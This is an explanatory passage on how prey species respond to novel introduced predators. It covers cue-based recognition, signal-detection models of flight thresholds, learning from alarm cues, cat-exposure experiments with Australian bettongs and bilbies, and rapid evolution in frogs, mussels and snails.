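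A kakapo, the flightless New Zealand parrot, has no history with cats when it first meets one. Its ancestors evolved with birds of prey, but an eagle and a cat hunt too differently to count as one archetype. The kakapo might still recognise the cat by a label it gives off, possibly the smell of digested meat, but that smell would have done little to warn the kakapo's ancestors of a bird diving from above. If the kakapo cannot use such a label, it falls into scenario 8 and does not recognise the cat.

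Seven out of eleven is a count of branches, not the rate at which prey recognise predators. Only scenarios 6 to 9 involve a first meeting with a novel predator, and they are split evenly. Some of the questions are hard to answer in advance. Carthey and Blumstein say it is impossible to define a "medium" time for a given species. Captivity shows how much the time can vary. *Do domestic budgerigars perceive predation risk?* reports that domesticated budgerigars could still tell a sparrowhawk from a cat by sight and sound. It also cites a study in which captive-bred birds lost their responses to predators within the first generation.

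### Specific and general cues

Prey respond to a novel predator when its cues are similar enough to those of familiar predators, and prey differ in how much similarity they require. Sih and colleagues call this the cue-similarity hypothesis. Some prey rely on specific cues, such as the scent of one species of fish. They waste little time on harmless animals, but may ignore a predator with a different scent. Other prey rely on general cues, such as any large moving object, the smell of any fish, or chemicals from an injured neighbour. They are more likely to respond to a novel predator, but they also hide from many harmless things.

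Prey that can easily escape at the last second can wait for a specific cue, especially if food is scarce and only found away from shelter. Prey that are bad at escaping need to respond to general cues, because they may not survive a late response. Sih and colleagues' reasoning implies that the prey most likely to fail to recognize a novel predator are those that could easily escape their old ones. This does little harm if the novel predator is equally easy to escape, but having escaped their old predators easily doesn't guarantee that.

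A small fish in Panama, *Astyanax ruberrimus*, responds to both kinds of cue. Its main native predator is a fish that ambushes prey at night. In the 1960s, people introduced the peacock bass, a larger fish that chases prey by day. *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis* (Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues, 2020) compared *Astyanax* from a stream without bass with *Astyanax* from a river where bass had lived since 1967. Fish from both places responded to an extract of injured *Astyanax* skin, but only fish from the river with bass responded to the scent of bass. The study covered just one site of each kind, so some other difference between the sites could explain the result. The skin extract is the more general cue. It would work for an attack by almost any predator, but only after the predator had injured another fish.

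Some prey may recognize an unfamiliar predator by cues that many predators share. In *Antipredator Responses to the Non-Native African Jewelfish*, mosquitofish, flagfish and grass shrimp from the Florida Everglades responded about as strongly to an introduced predatory fish as to a native one. But the mosquitofish and flagfish also responded to the introduced fish's chemical cues alone, so that kind of predator may have been less new to them than it seemed.

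Prey that use two cues can respond to either one, or only to both together. Suppose that harmless animals give off cue A 10% of the time and cue B 10% of the time, while familiar predators give off each cue 95% of the time. A novel predator gives off A as often as a familiar predator does, but B only as often as a harmless animal. If the two cues occur independently of each other, prey respond at these rates:

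| | Respond to A or B | Respond only to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless animal | 19% | 1% |
| Familiar predator | 99.8% | 90% |
| Novel predator | 95.5% | 9.5% |

Prey that require both cues have almost no false alarms and still recognize most familiar predators. But they can miss a novel predator that lacks just one of the cues, even if the other is obvious.

Young lemon damselfish, which live on coral reefs, can learn to recognise unfamiliar predators by smell, using both their diet and their relatedness to a known predator. Mitchell and colleagues taught damselfish to fear the moon wrasse, a predator that had been eating fish, by combining its odour with chemicals from injured damselfish. The damselfish then also fed less when they smelled a closely related predator that had eaten fish, but they ignored a closely related harmless species that had eaten squid. When Mitchell and colleagues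 swapped the diets, the damselfish responded to the harmless species, which had now eaten fish, and ignored the predator, which had now eaten squid. They also ignored a distantly related predator that had eaten fish.

In a further experiment, some damselfish learned about a moon wrasse that had eaten squid, and they responded only to species that had eaten squid. So they learn the combination of species and diet that came with the injury, rather than treating fish in the diet as a sign of danger in itself. This helps them ignore harmless relatives of a predator, but they could miss a dangerous relative because of what it had recently eaten.

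Birds sometimes need a combination of cues too. In *Strange features are no better than no features*, Fišer, Strnadová and colleagues (2025) placed dummy birds near the nests of 18 pairs of red-backed shrikes, small songbirds that attack kestrels to protect their chicks. The shrikes attacked an ordinary kestrel dummy more than a pigeon dummy. But when a dummy with a kestrel's size and colours had a pigeon's eyes, beak and feet, or none at all, they attacked it no more than the pigeon. In an earlier experiment, giving a kestrel dummy the colours of an unfamiliar bird of prey also protected it from attack. Shrikes therefore seem to need to see both a raptor's features and a kestrel's colours before they attack. Fišer and colleagues say the shrikes may instead have recognised a kestrel but seen that it had no weapons.

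### Where to set the threshold

Many cues vary in strength, so prey need a threshold above which they respond. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions based on unreliable evidence, gives the best threshold for a simple case.

Let x be the strength of a cue. For harmless animals, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). For familiar predators it follows N(d,1), so d measures how easy it is to tell the two apart. Fleeing from a harmless animal is a false alarm, and failing to flee from a predator is a miss. Prey should flee when the expected loss from staying is greater than the expected loss from fleeing:

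P(danger) × f(x − d) × cost of a miss > P(safe) × f(x) × cost of a false alarm,

where f is the height of the standard bell curve. Now collect everything that does not depend on the cue into one number:

b = P(safe) × cost of a false alarm / (P(danger) × cost of a miss).

The condition becomes f(x − d)/f(x) > b. In words, the cue has to be more than b times as likely to come from a predator as from a harmless animal. Since f(x) is proportional to exp(−x²/2), the ratio on the left equals exp(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms gives dx − d²/2 > ln(b), so prey should flee when

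x > d/2 + ln(b)/d.

The first term is the midpoint between the two bell curves. The second term lowers the threshold when b is less than 1, which happens when misses matter more than false alarms after accounting for how often each could occur. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) use the same model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, and their condition for the best amount of bias gives the same threshold.

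If 5% of the animals a prey species meets are dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, then b = 0.95 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.19. We can compare prey whose familiar predators are easy to distinguish from harmless animals (d = 3) with prey whose familiar predators are hard to distinguish (d = 1) when both meet a novel predator. The novel predator's cues follow N(0.5, 1), so it seems only slightly more dangerous than a harmless animal.

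| | Easy to distinguish (d = 3) | Hard to distinguish (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | −1.16 |
| Flee from a familiar predator | 98% | 98% |
| Flee from a harmless animal | 17% | 88% |
| Flee from the novel predator | 33% | 95% |

Both kinds of prey flee from 98% of familiar predators, so they would seem equally well defended to an observer who saw only those encounters. But the prey with the easy task flee from the novel predator only a third of the time. The prey with the hard task nearly always flee from it, though only because they flee from almost everything. The formula for the threshold doesn't include the novel predator, just as the defender's payoff table had no column for the unknown attack C.

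### When good discrimination becomes a weakness

In *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) modelled how prey respond to novel predators. They found that prey that evolved where danger was easy to distinguish from safety can be more vulnerable to them. When familiar predators stand out clearly, prey can respond only to strong cues, avoiding most false alarms while still detecting nearly every predator. They then miss a novel predator that gives weaker cues. When familiar predators are hard to pick out, prey have to respond to faint cues, so they also detect the novel predator.

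In the same example, if each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 100, then over 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with familiar predators, the prey with the easy task lose about 263 and the prey with the hard task lose about 910. If novel predators replace the familiar ones, the losses rise to about 3,525 and 1,075, so the prey with the easy task lose more than three times as much as the prey with the hard task.

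The prey with the hard task gain little from their senses, though. If they fled from everything, they would lose 950, only 40 more than they lose by using cues. Turner and colleagues point out that sensing also uses resources (a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy), so an animal may do better to ignore cues and maintain a constant defence. In this example, that would be true if the prey lost more than 40 per 1,000 encounters by maintaining the ability to sense predators.

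Easy discrimination makes prey more vulnerable to a novel predator only if they have had enough dangerous encounters, or misses are harmful enough, to make a low threshold worthwhile. If only 1 in 500 animals is dangerous, b rises to about 5, and false alarms matter more than misses. Both kinds of prey then have thresholds slightly above 2, and they flee from the novel predator only about 6% of the time with the easy task and 5% with the hard one.

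A more dangerous past can also help prey that can easily tell predators from harmless animals. For d = 3, prey have about a 16% chance of fleeing from the novel predator if 1% of past encounters were dangerous, 33% if 5% were, and 53% if 20% were. Ehlman and colleagues similarly found that a history with more abundant or more diverse predators can reduce the harm from some novel ones, but under some conditions they found the opposite.

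### Hunger and false alarms

The harm from a false alarm, treated as fixed so far, depends on how hungry the animal is. Hiding means missing a meal, which a well-fed animal can survive but a starving one may not. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* (Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, 2017) presents a model in which the threshold depends on an animal's energy reserves. In each period, the animal either hides and loses one unit of energy, or feeds and gains one. It dies if its reserves reach zero. In the main example, it reproduces when it reaches ten units, which uses up six.

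Trimmer and colleagues found that an animal with lower reserves should need a stronger cue of danger before it hides. With one unit of reserves left, it should feed whatever the danger. Animals with large reserves also have more to lose because they are closer to reproducing, so they should be more careful.

Hunger can remove much of the protection that a low threshold gives. In the earlier example with 5% danger, if hunger makes a false alarm five times as harmful, b rises from 0.19 to 0.95. Prey with the hard task then flee from the novel predator 52% of the time instead of 95%, and prey with the easy task flee 16% instead of 33%. Prey that often hide from familiar predators may be hungrier when a novel one arrives, which may partly explain why a more dangerous past does not always help.

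Trimmer and colleagues mainly studied the opposite mistake, where prey flee from new animals that look dangerous but are harmless, such as tourists. In their model, tourists never kill prey, and prey never starve, because they always feed when their reserves get low. But prey can still die sooner when tourists arrive, because they hide so often that they run short of energy and then have to feed even when predators may be near.

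The effect on reproduction can be even larger. In one example, a common but harmless newcomer reduced the expected number of offspring by about 75%. Even after the prey had evolved the best thresholds for their new surroundings, the reduction was more than 60%. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, so the prey would gain much more from learning to tell the newcomers from real predators. In another example, people arrived and killed half the predators. At some levels of human presence, prey then lived longer but had fewer young.

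Prey that had easily told predators from harmless animals in the past also suffered more from these harmless newcomers, as long as the newcomers closely resembled predators. These prey had rarely needed to hide before, so the extra hiding was a bigger change for them. They can therefore be more vulnerable to both mistakes, ignoring a predator that looks safe and hiding from a safe animal that looks like a predator.

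### What the models assume

The worked example and Trimmer and colleagues' model both assume that prey start with the best thresholds for their old environment and keep using them at first. For the thresholds to be the best, evolution or learning must have fitted them to how common predators were, how their cues varied and how harmful each kind of mistake was. Because prey keep the old thresholds at first, the example and the model suit first contact better than later encounters. Trimmer and colleagues also treat the danger in each period as independent of the danger in the last, although a real predator may stay nearby for days, and they assume that an animal finds the same amount of food every time it feeds.

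A single threshold works because the bell curves have the same width. If predators' cues varied much more than those of harmless animals, prey could do best by fleeing from both unusually strong and unusually weak cues. Fear of anything unfamiliar would have a somewhat similar effect.

It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to real prey. Carthey and colleagues could not say how reliably Australian prey distinguished native predators from harmless animals in the past, which is what d measures. That makes it hard to test the plausible idea that these prey were vulnerable to foxes and cats because their native predators had been easy to recognise. Researchers could test it more directly by comparing how populations of one species respond to the same novel predator when their familiar predators differ in how easy they are to recognise.

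The most important simplification may be that every cue lies on a single scale from safe to dangerous. Trimmer and colleagues note that prey might later learn to use a new smell or sound to tell animals apart. Until they do, a predator could differ from harmless animals in many ways that don't affect the prey's response. If none of these differences change where its cues fall on the scale, its cues follow N(0,1), as those of harmless animals do, and prey flee from both equally often. In the worked example, prey with the easy task flee 17% of the time and prey with the hard task flee 88% of the time.

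## How fast individuals learn to recognise a new predator

Some prey learn to fear an unfamiliar smell after encountering it once. Fish and tadpoles can do this without being attacked, by using alarm cues, chemicals released from the skin of an injured neighbour. Mammals that live alongside introduced cats also become warier, though this seems to take months, and it is less clear that their wariness helps them survive.

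### Learning from alarm cues

Suppose a largemouth bass gets into a desert spring and catches a pupfish, a small fish that has never met a bass. The bite tears the pupfish's skin, and chemicals from the skin reach the other pupfish together with the smell of the bass. The skin chemicals alarm them, so they sink towards the bottom and move less, which makes them harder to find. They also learn to associate the two smells, so the next time they smell a bass, they sink and slow down even if no fish is injured.

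Wisenden, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Acquired predator recognition via epidermal alarm cues but not dietary alarm cues*, tested whether Shoshone pupfish can learn to recognise a predator from chemical alarm cues. These fish live in the Death Valley region of California, where only isolated springs and streams have remained since the large lakes disappeared about 10,000 years ago, and they evolved without other fish species. There was some reason to doubt that they could learn, because the Pahrump poolfish, another isolated desert fish, doesn't respond even to chemicals from the skin of its own species.

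The pupfish responded to the skin chemicals. Wisenden and colleagues then divided 48 pupfish, nearly all Shoshone, into three groups of 16 and trained each fish once. One or two days later, they exposed every fish to the smell of bass that had been eating earthworms.

| Smell during training | Behaviour during training | Response to worm-fed bass later |
|---|---|---|
| Worm-fed bass | Baseline | Baseline |
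| Worm-fed bass and pupfish skin | Lower in the water and less active | Lower in the water and less active |
| Bass that had eaten pupfish | No clear difference from baseline | No clear difference from baseline |

One session with the skin extract was enough for the pupfish to learn to recognise the bass. Fish trained with the extract differed from the baseline group in depth (p = 0.016) and activity (p = 0.011), but differed only in activity from the third group, whose bass had just eaten seven pupfish. Some prey can smell that a predator has been eating their own kind. Pupfish apparently can't, so they would learn from a nearby attack but not from the smell of a bass that had eaten pupfish elsewhere.

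Populations of the same species can differ in what they learn. In *Widespread learned predator recognition to an alien predator across populations*, Polo-Cavia, Arribas and colleagues (2023) studied western spadefoot toads in Spain, where people introduced the red swamp crayfish in the 1970s. The crayfish eats large numbers of eggs and tadpoles. The team collected eggs from six toad populations and raised the tadpoles in a laboratory, so that none had any experience of predators.

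The experiment used 404 tadpoles. About half spent a night in water containing crayfish scent and an extract of crushed tadpoles, and the rest spent it in water with the crayfish scent alone. The crayfish had eaten only spinach, and then nothing for several days, so their scent carried no trace of eaten tadpoles. The next day, the team watched each tadpole for half an hour in clean water and half an hour in crayfish-scented water, and counted how often it crossed lines on the bottom of its container. Tadpoles in danger tend to keep still, so a tadpole that moved less in the scented water had probably recognised the scent as dangerous.

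Tadpoles from two populations recognised the crayfish scent without training. Of the other four populations, three learned to recognise it after one night with the alarm cue, and one did not. It isn't clear why that population failed to learn. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, trained tadpoles survived better when they met live crayfish, which suggests that this learning is useful. The three southern populations learned about equally well. They live in well-connected ponds in a region that crayfish reached about fifty years ago. The central populations, where crayfish arrived later and the ponds are less connected, differed from one another.

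### Learning from real predators

Large mammals can also adjust within a lifetime. In 2001, Berger, Swenson and Persson reported how moose fared when wolves and brown bears returned after decades of absence. Wallach and colleagues describe the moose as less responsive to the predators' sounds and scents, and more vulnerable to them at first. But West, Letnic and colleagues (2017) note in *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal* that moose were responding to wolf howls within a single generation of the wolves' return. Unlike prey facing a truly novel predator, these moose had the advantage of ancestors that evolved with wolves and bears. Wallach and colleagues say nobody has tested whether inexperienced prey learn about native predators faster than about introduced ones.

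Prey that evolved alongside a predator do not always respond to it if they have never encountered it. The red swamp crayfish that threatens Spanish tadpoles is prey for largemouth bass in its native Louisiana. Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, compared wild crayfish there with crayfish from farms, where farmers drain the ponds and filter the water to keep fish out. Wild crayfish that smelled bass spent about 80% of their time hiding in a piece of pipe, while farmed crayfish that smelled bass hid no more than they did in clean water.

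Martin then tied 25 crayfish of each kind to stakes along the shores of five lakes. After 24 hours, about 45% of the wild crayfish and 15% of the farmed ones were still there. This is a threefold difference in survival, though the paper's summary describes it as a threefold increase in predation. Predators took about 85% of the farmed crayfish and 55% of the wild ones, so predation was roughly one and a half times as high among the farmed crayfish.

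Learning may not explain all of this difference. Farmed crayfish may differ from wild ones in diet and health, and Martin did not know how many generations of their ancestors had lived on farms. Enough generations without fish could have weakened an inherited fear of bass. The lakes also contained birds, mammals and other fish that could have eaten the crayfish.

### Learning from one another

Prey can also learn from a neighbour's alarm. When an experienced animal reacts to a predator that a young one does not know, the young one associates the alarm it sees or hears with the predator, and later reacts to the predator by itself. It can then teach others in the same way. No further attack is necessary, but the predator has to be present when the experienced animal shows its alarm.

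Ross, Letnic and colleagues (2019), in *Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure*, describe an American experiment with captive juvenile black-tailed prairie dogs, which are burrowing rodents. Some juveniles trained with an experienced adult and others trained without one. After release, those trained with an adult survived better than the others, and about as well as juveniles raised in the wild.

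Learning by witnessing attacks matters most when attacks are usually fatal. Suppose a predator attacks a colony of 100 naive animals and kills four out of every five it attacks, while the fifth escapes and learns. If animals learn only from being attacked, 80 are dead and 20 have learned after the predator has attacked each of them once. Now suppose three naive neighbours witness each attack and learn from it. If the predator attacks only naive animals, each attack reduces their number by four, so after 25 attacks no naive animals are left, 20 animals are dead and 80 have learned. Alarm calls could reduce the deaths further, because animals that have learned could teach others before the next attack.

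### Bettongs living with cats

The longest-running experiments on learning about a new predator come from Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia that is home to burrowing bettongs. These nocturnal marsupials weigh about 1.5 kg and live together in burrows. They had disappeared from mainland Australia by the 1960s, largely because of foxes and cats. The reserve's bettongs came from islands that had been mostly isolated from predatory mammals for over 7,000 years.

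In October 2014, West and colleagues moved 352 bettongs into a 26-square-kilometre paddock containing one feral cat. They added five more cats, all sterilised, between June and August 2015. They put other bettongs in a paddock without cats as a control group. To measure wariness, someone walked slowly towards a radio-collared bettong at night and recorded how close they got before it fled.

After six months, the two groups had changed by about the same amount. By 12 months, the distance at which bettongs fled had increased by about 18 metres more in the group living with cats than in the control group, and the gap was similar at 18 months. Many bettongs may not have met a cat in the first six months, when there was only one in the whole paddock, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that they learn slowly. The bettongs living with cats also approached food trays more slowly than the control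 group, but they spent no more time looking up while they ate.

Most of the increase in flight distance probably came from learning, because West and colleagues compared each bettong with its own earlier behaviour. Natural selection can remove bold animals, but it can't make a surviving bettong flee sooner than it used to. Selection could still have raised the average if bettongs that failed to learn died first. By 18 months, the number of measured animals in the group living with cats had fallen from 16 to seven, but the team confirmed only two cat kills among the collared bettongs. Moseby (2018) found that no physical or behavioural trait measured before release predicted which bettongs survived, and suggested that the cats may not have killed enough of them to cause strong selection.

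These bettongs were fleeing from a person, so the experiment shows general wariness rather than recognition of cats. Steindler (2020) gives more direct evidence that bettongs learned to recognise cats by sight after living with them for 8 to 15 months. Wallach and colleagues cite another study in which bettongs with experience of cats responded to the scent of cats, while inexperienced ones did not.

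Within four years, the bettongs living with cats were also larger and faster. In *Predator exposure enhances the escape behaviour of a small marsupial* (2021), Tay, Fleming and colleagues startled bettongs from both populations in a runway. Those from the population with cats reacted more strongly and ran faster, though their paths were no harder to follow. Heavier animals made longer bounds and ran faster in that population, but not among bettongs without experience of cats. Tay and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced animals were less motivated to flee.

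It is harder to say how much of this was learning, because Tay and colleagues compared different animals rather than the same animals over time. They attribute the results to "selection and/or individual learning". Learning could explain why bettongs fled sooner, but it is unlikely to explain larger feet. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, found larger hind feet even in the offspring of cat-exposed bettongs, which points to inherited change.

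### Do experienced animals survive better?

The best evidence that wariness helps an animal survive comes from greater bilbies. Ross and colleagues compared bilbies that had lived with a low density of cats for two years with bilbies from a paddock without cats. They first put 36 of them, one at a time, into an artificial burrow in a small pen. In the first five minutes after coming out, the cat-exposed bilbies moved less and spent more time under vegetation than the others. The two groups no longer clearly differed by the last five minutes of the 15-minute test.

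In June 2017, the team released bilbies from both populations into another paddock, where cats were more common. They fitted radio transmitters to 21 from each population and tracked them for up to 40 days. In the first week, 43% of the inexperienced bilbies and 14% of the cat-exposed ones died. Among animals whose fate was known, 71% of the inexperienced bilbies and 33% of the cat-exposed ones died over the whole period (p = 0.042). Every death was consistent with a cat attack, and the team found cat DNA on all the carcasses it analysed. The sample was small, with 14 deaths, and 12 animals dropped out because their transmitters fell off.

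Ross and colleagues could not tell whether the cat-exposed bilbies had learned or whether cats had already killed the careless ones. Selection could produce the same figures without any learning. Suppose that 43% of bilbies are naturally cautious, and that a third of cautious bilbies and all careless ones would die after such a release. A group not previously exposed to cats would then lose 71% of its members. If cats had already killed every careless bilby in the exposed group, that group would lose 33%.

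This is an extreme example, and it requires cats to have killed a great many bilbies. The team found bilby remains in the droppings and stomachs of cats from the training paddock, but didn't know how many bilbies the cats had killed. Cameras showed that bilby numbers there had increased. So learning probably explains some of the difference, but the experiment can't show how much.

In *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial*, Bannister, Letnic and colleagues (2021) released bettongs that had lived with cats for at least three years alongside inexperienced ones at a new site. They did this twice, first with a moderate density of cats and then with a low one. The experienced bettongs survived no better than the inexperienced ones in either release. When cats were scarce, bettongs with larger hind feet survived longer.

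Bannister and colleagues suggest that the cat-exposed population may not yet have changed enough, or that cats may simply have "outgunned" the bettongs. The second explanation would put the bettongs at level 3 of naivety, where a reasonable response still fails. If so, learning more about what a cat looks or smells like would not help them much. West and colleagues suggested that social animals might learn better because they share warrens and call to each other. But the survival advantage appeared in bilbies, which are mostly solitary, and not in the more social bettongs. The releases took place under different conditions, so this is only weak evidence against their idea.

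Conservationists are now trying the method on a larger scale. The Wild Deserts project has released 72 western quolls and 305 bilbies into a 100-square-kilometre area of Sturt National Park in New South Wales, where managers keep predator numbers low (Dubbo Photo News, *First Nations trainees play key role in conservation milestone*). In October 2025, the team caught a total of 57 quolls, bilbies and golden bandicoots there. ARR.News (2025) reports that some of the quolls and bilbies had survived for more than a year, though cats had killed others. These figures don't give a survival rate, because some animals had left the area and the team would not have caught all those that remained. There was also no comparison group of animals without experience of cats, so the figures can't show whether learning kept the survivors alive.

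### Training before release

Conservationists have a strong reason to try training animals to recognise predators. Ross and colleagues report that only 123 of 380 attempts to move animals to new sites in Australia between 1880 and 2009 succeeded, and that introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures involving mammals. Most training pairs a picture, model, scent or call of a predator with something unpleasant, such as alarm calls, simulated attacks, water pistols or flung elastic bands.

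Such training often changes behaviour, but there is little evidence that it saves lives. At Arid Recovery, trainers exposed bilbies to cat scent during a frightening encounter with a fake cat. When someone later disturbed their burrows and left cat scent there, trained bilbies moved to new burrows, while untrained ones tended to return to the same ones. The trainers then released both groups among cats outside the reserve. Only one bilby from each group died in the first six months, so the trial couldn't show whether training helped them survive.

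Prey seem to learn more from real predators than from models. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, also described by Ross and colleagues, captive-bred houbara bustards heard alarm calls while facing either a live, muzzled fox or a model fox. Only the birds exposed to the live fox survived better after release. They may have learned from how the live fox moved or behaved, which a trainer could easily fail to reproduce. When prey live alongside predators, nobody has to work out in advance which cues matter, but some of the prey will die. Ross and colleagues warn that this method may not suit small species or those that have lived without predators for a very long time.

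Captive-bred animals can also do badly for reasons that predator training would not fix. *Tailoring Release Protocols to Individual Species and Sites* (Moseby, Hill and Lavery, 2014) reports that in one set of releases at Arid Recovery, captive-bred stick-nest rats chose sparser shelter than wild ones and died more often, even though the release area had no cats or foxes. Captive-bred bilbies did no worse than wild ones, but the comparison included only 12 bilbies.

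### When prey cannot learn

Prey can learn about a new predator if some survive or witness an attack, the attack leaves a cue they can connect to the predator, and the predator returns in a similar form.

Albatross chicks on Kerguelen have little chance to learn about cats because they rarely survive or witness an attack. But a quoll that survives an attack could learn from it, and West and colleagues mention that many western quolls escaped from cats after one release, often with terrible injuries.

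Even so, survivors may be too few or may learn too late. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) compares the burrowing bettong with the desert bettong, both of which disappeared from mainland Australia. The burrowing bettong survived on islands where people had not introduced cats or foxes, but the desert bettong had no such island populations and is extinct. Over so large an area, some bettongs must have escaped from a cat or fox at least once. If these predators caused the losses, as the paper argues, whatever the survivors learned was not enough to save either species on the mainland.

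Pahrump poolfish can miss the warning from a nearby attack because they don't respond to the chemicals that an injured poolfish releases. Introduced predators have severely reduced their numbers. A new predator can also go unrecognised when the losses are obvious but their cause is not, as on Guam, where Savidge first looked for a disease.

Learning is also of limited use if the predator stays away for too long. Martin cites studies in which learned responses lasted for weeks without another encounter, and Moseby (2024) found that some of the wariness bettongs had acquired from living with cats lasted for several months after the bettongs moved. More immediate caution can fade faster. Chen, Dawson and Fleming (2023), in *Housework or vigilance?*, filmed wild bilbies at burrows in Western Australia. Clearing soil from a burrow is risky because a bilby with its head in the entrance can't see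 or hear much. Bilbies spent about 15% of their time on camera clearing soil before a cat visited and 5% in the five days afterwards, but they were doing more of it again by the seventh day. They may have remembered the cat but judged, after a week without another visit, that the danger had passed.

Prey may fail to recognise a predator that differs from the one they learned to fear, even when the memory is fresh. Martin describes an experiment in which wallabies trained to fear foxes also became wary of cats, which have similar faces, but not of goats. Goats are harmless, but the wallabies might also have ignored a dangerous animal that looked nothing like a fox. Lemon damselfish that had learned to fear one predator did not recognise a close relative of it after the relative's diet changed.

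## How fast defences evolve, and how fast they are lost

A population can change even if its members can't learn. When some animals inherit a trait that helps them survive a new predator, they leave more young than the others, and the trait becomes more common. This can happen within a few generations, but the population can also die out first.

### Frogs that leave the water sooner

Italian agile frogs lay their eggs in ponds and ditches in northern Italy, where their tadpoles stay until they turn into froglets. In the early 2000s the red swamp crayfish, the American species that also eats Spanish tadpoles, began to spread through Lombardy.

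In *Rapid adaptation to invasive predators overwhelms natural gradients of intraspecific variation*, Melotto, Manenti and Ficetola (2020) had measurements from 2003, just before the invasive predator arrived. They had raised tadpoles from five populations at the same temperature, and those from the cold foothills of the Alps became froglets about four days earlier than those from the warmer lowlands. Cold water slows growth, so the foothill frogs had probably evolved faster development to compensate.

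In 2017 the team raised tadpoles from nine populations, six of which crayfish had reached between 2004 and 2009. Tadpoles from those six became froglets about ten days earlier, on average, than those from the other three, and the old difference between foothills and lowlands had disappeared. The change took 8 to 14 years, or three to six frog generations.

Tadpoles that leave the water sooner are exposed to crayfish for fewer days, whether or not they can recognise a crayfish. Tadpoles from ponds invaded by crayfish developed quickly even when raised with none nearby. Faster development would also help against any other predator that stays in the water, but not against one that hunts from the bank.

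Even before the invasion, the frogs could probably develop faster when they sensed a crayfish, and natural selection seems to have made the faster pace permanent. The team raised half of the tadpoles beside a live crayfish behind a net, and even tadpoles from crayfish-free ponds developed faster there, possibly because the crayfish smells like a native European one. Tadpoles from invaded foothill ponds were fast to begin with, and a nearby crayfish made little further difference, perhaps because the tadpoles were already developing almost as fast as their bodies allow.

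Fast development leaves less time to feed. Froglets that had developed faster were smaller, had shorter legs and jumped less far. But froglets from invaded ponds were larger than expected from their short development, and overall they were about as big and jumped about as far as froglets from uninvaded ponds. Melotto and colleagues think extra growth made up for most of the loss, though they did not measure other possible harms, such as changes in physiology.

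The evidence that the frogs evolved is good but indirect. Conditions differed between the 2003 and 2017 experiments, so the team inferred the change by comparing invaded with uninvaded ponds instead of comparing the two years directly. They could not completely rule out non-genetic effects passed from mothers to eggs. One of the five populations from 2003 had died out by 2017, so the frogs they tested came only from populations that had survived.

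Other amphibians have responded less. Nunes, Orizaola and colleagues (2014), in *Morphological and life-history responses of anurans to predation by an invasive crayfish*, studied all nine frog and toad species in an area of Portugal about 25 years after the same crayfish arrived. They raised tadpoles near a caged native dragonfly larva or a caged crayfish, and fed both predators tadpoles of the species being tested. Eight species changed their shape or development near the dragonfly, but only four did so near the crayfish. This could understate how much the species had adapted, because the experiment would miss a species that had come to develop faster whether or not a crayfish was nearby, as the Italian frogs had.

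### Mussels that respond to a new crab

The frogs' change made recognition less important, but blue mussels in New England seem to have gained the ability to recognise a new predator, the Asian shore crab. Aaren Freeman and James Byers reported in *Science* in 2006 that the mussels had come to respond to the crab within about 15 years of its arrival, and Freeman's doctoral thesis (2007) also describes the work. Mussels from southern New England, where the crab was established, grew thicker shells when exposed to its chemicals in the water, but mussels from further north, where the crab had not arrived, did not. Both groups thickened their shells in response to the European green crab, which had arrived much earlier.

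The northern mussels therefore already had a suitable defence, but the new crab did not trigger it. The southern mussels only had to evolve a response to one more cue, which is presumably easier than evolving a new kind of shell. In Live Science's *Mussels Evolve in an Evolutionary Heartbeat*, Byers suggested that the mussels were ready to adapt because so many other species already ate them.

Other biologists disputed the result in *Comment on "Divergent induced responses to an invasive predator"* (2007). They objected that samples from some sites probably included a second species of mussel, that the chemical cues could be interpreted in other ways, and that Freeman and Byers had not shown that thicker shells helped. The first objection seems the most serious, because different mixes of species in the north and south could respond differently without any evolution. On the third, Freeman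 found that mussels that had responded to green crabs were better protected against them, which makes a benefit against the new crab plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

Freeman also found a weakness in defences that depend on cues. Mussels grow heavier shells when they detect green crabs and stronger closing muscles when they detect sea stars. When they detected both at once, they developed neither defence, and both predators ate them as readily as before.

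Comparisons of this kind can also mislead if they include too few populations. More than 20 years ago, an experiment on a marine snail in the Gulf of Maine compared one northern population that had met green crabs recently with one southern population that had lived with them since about 1900. The northern snails thickened their shells more. Corbett and Trussell's *Local and Regional Geographic Variation in Inducible Defenses* repeated the comparison with six populations from each region and found no clear difference. Snails exposed to crabs had slightly thicker shells in both regions, by 3.3% in the north and 1.7% in the south. The northern and southern snails may have become more alike since the first experiment, perhaps partly because the sea has warmed, or the original two populations may have been unrepresentative.

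Long contact with the crab may have reduced how much the defence limits the growth of snails' body tissue. Northern snails exposed to crabs ended up with 16.7% less tissue than unexposed ones, while southern snails, which have lived with the crab longer, ended up with 6.9% less. The difference between regions was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

### Six generations or two hundred

Anton and colleagues, whose meta-analysis found naivety in water but not on land, estimated that prey take an average of about 200 generations to develop defences against an introduced predator. For the Italian frogs, that would be nearly 500 years. But Wallach and colleagues found no relationship between small mammals' wariness and the number of generations since they first met the predator.

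This second finding is weaker than it sounds. Wallach and colleagues estimated that wariness rose by 0.003 per generation on the Hedges' g scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.014. At the top of that range, wariness would rise by 0.7 in 50 generations, more than the average response of 0.6, so the data don't rule out a fairly steep improvement. The better evidence against a slow process is that these mammals were already about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones, although they had lived with the introduced ones for less than 200 years.

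Both results could be right, because they describe different animals. If small land mammals learn or adapt within the first few generations, a biologist who arrives 50 generations later will find no further trend. Anton and colleagues combined many kinds of prey, including aquatic animals, which may adapt more slowly.

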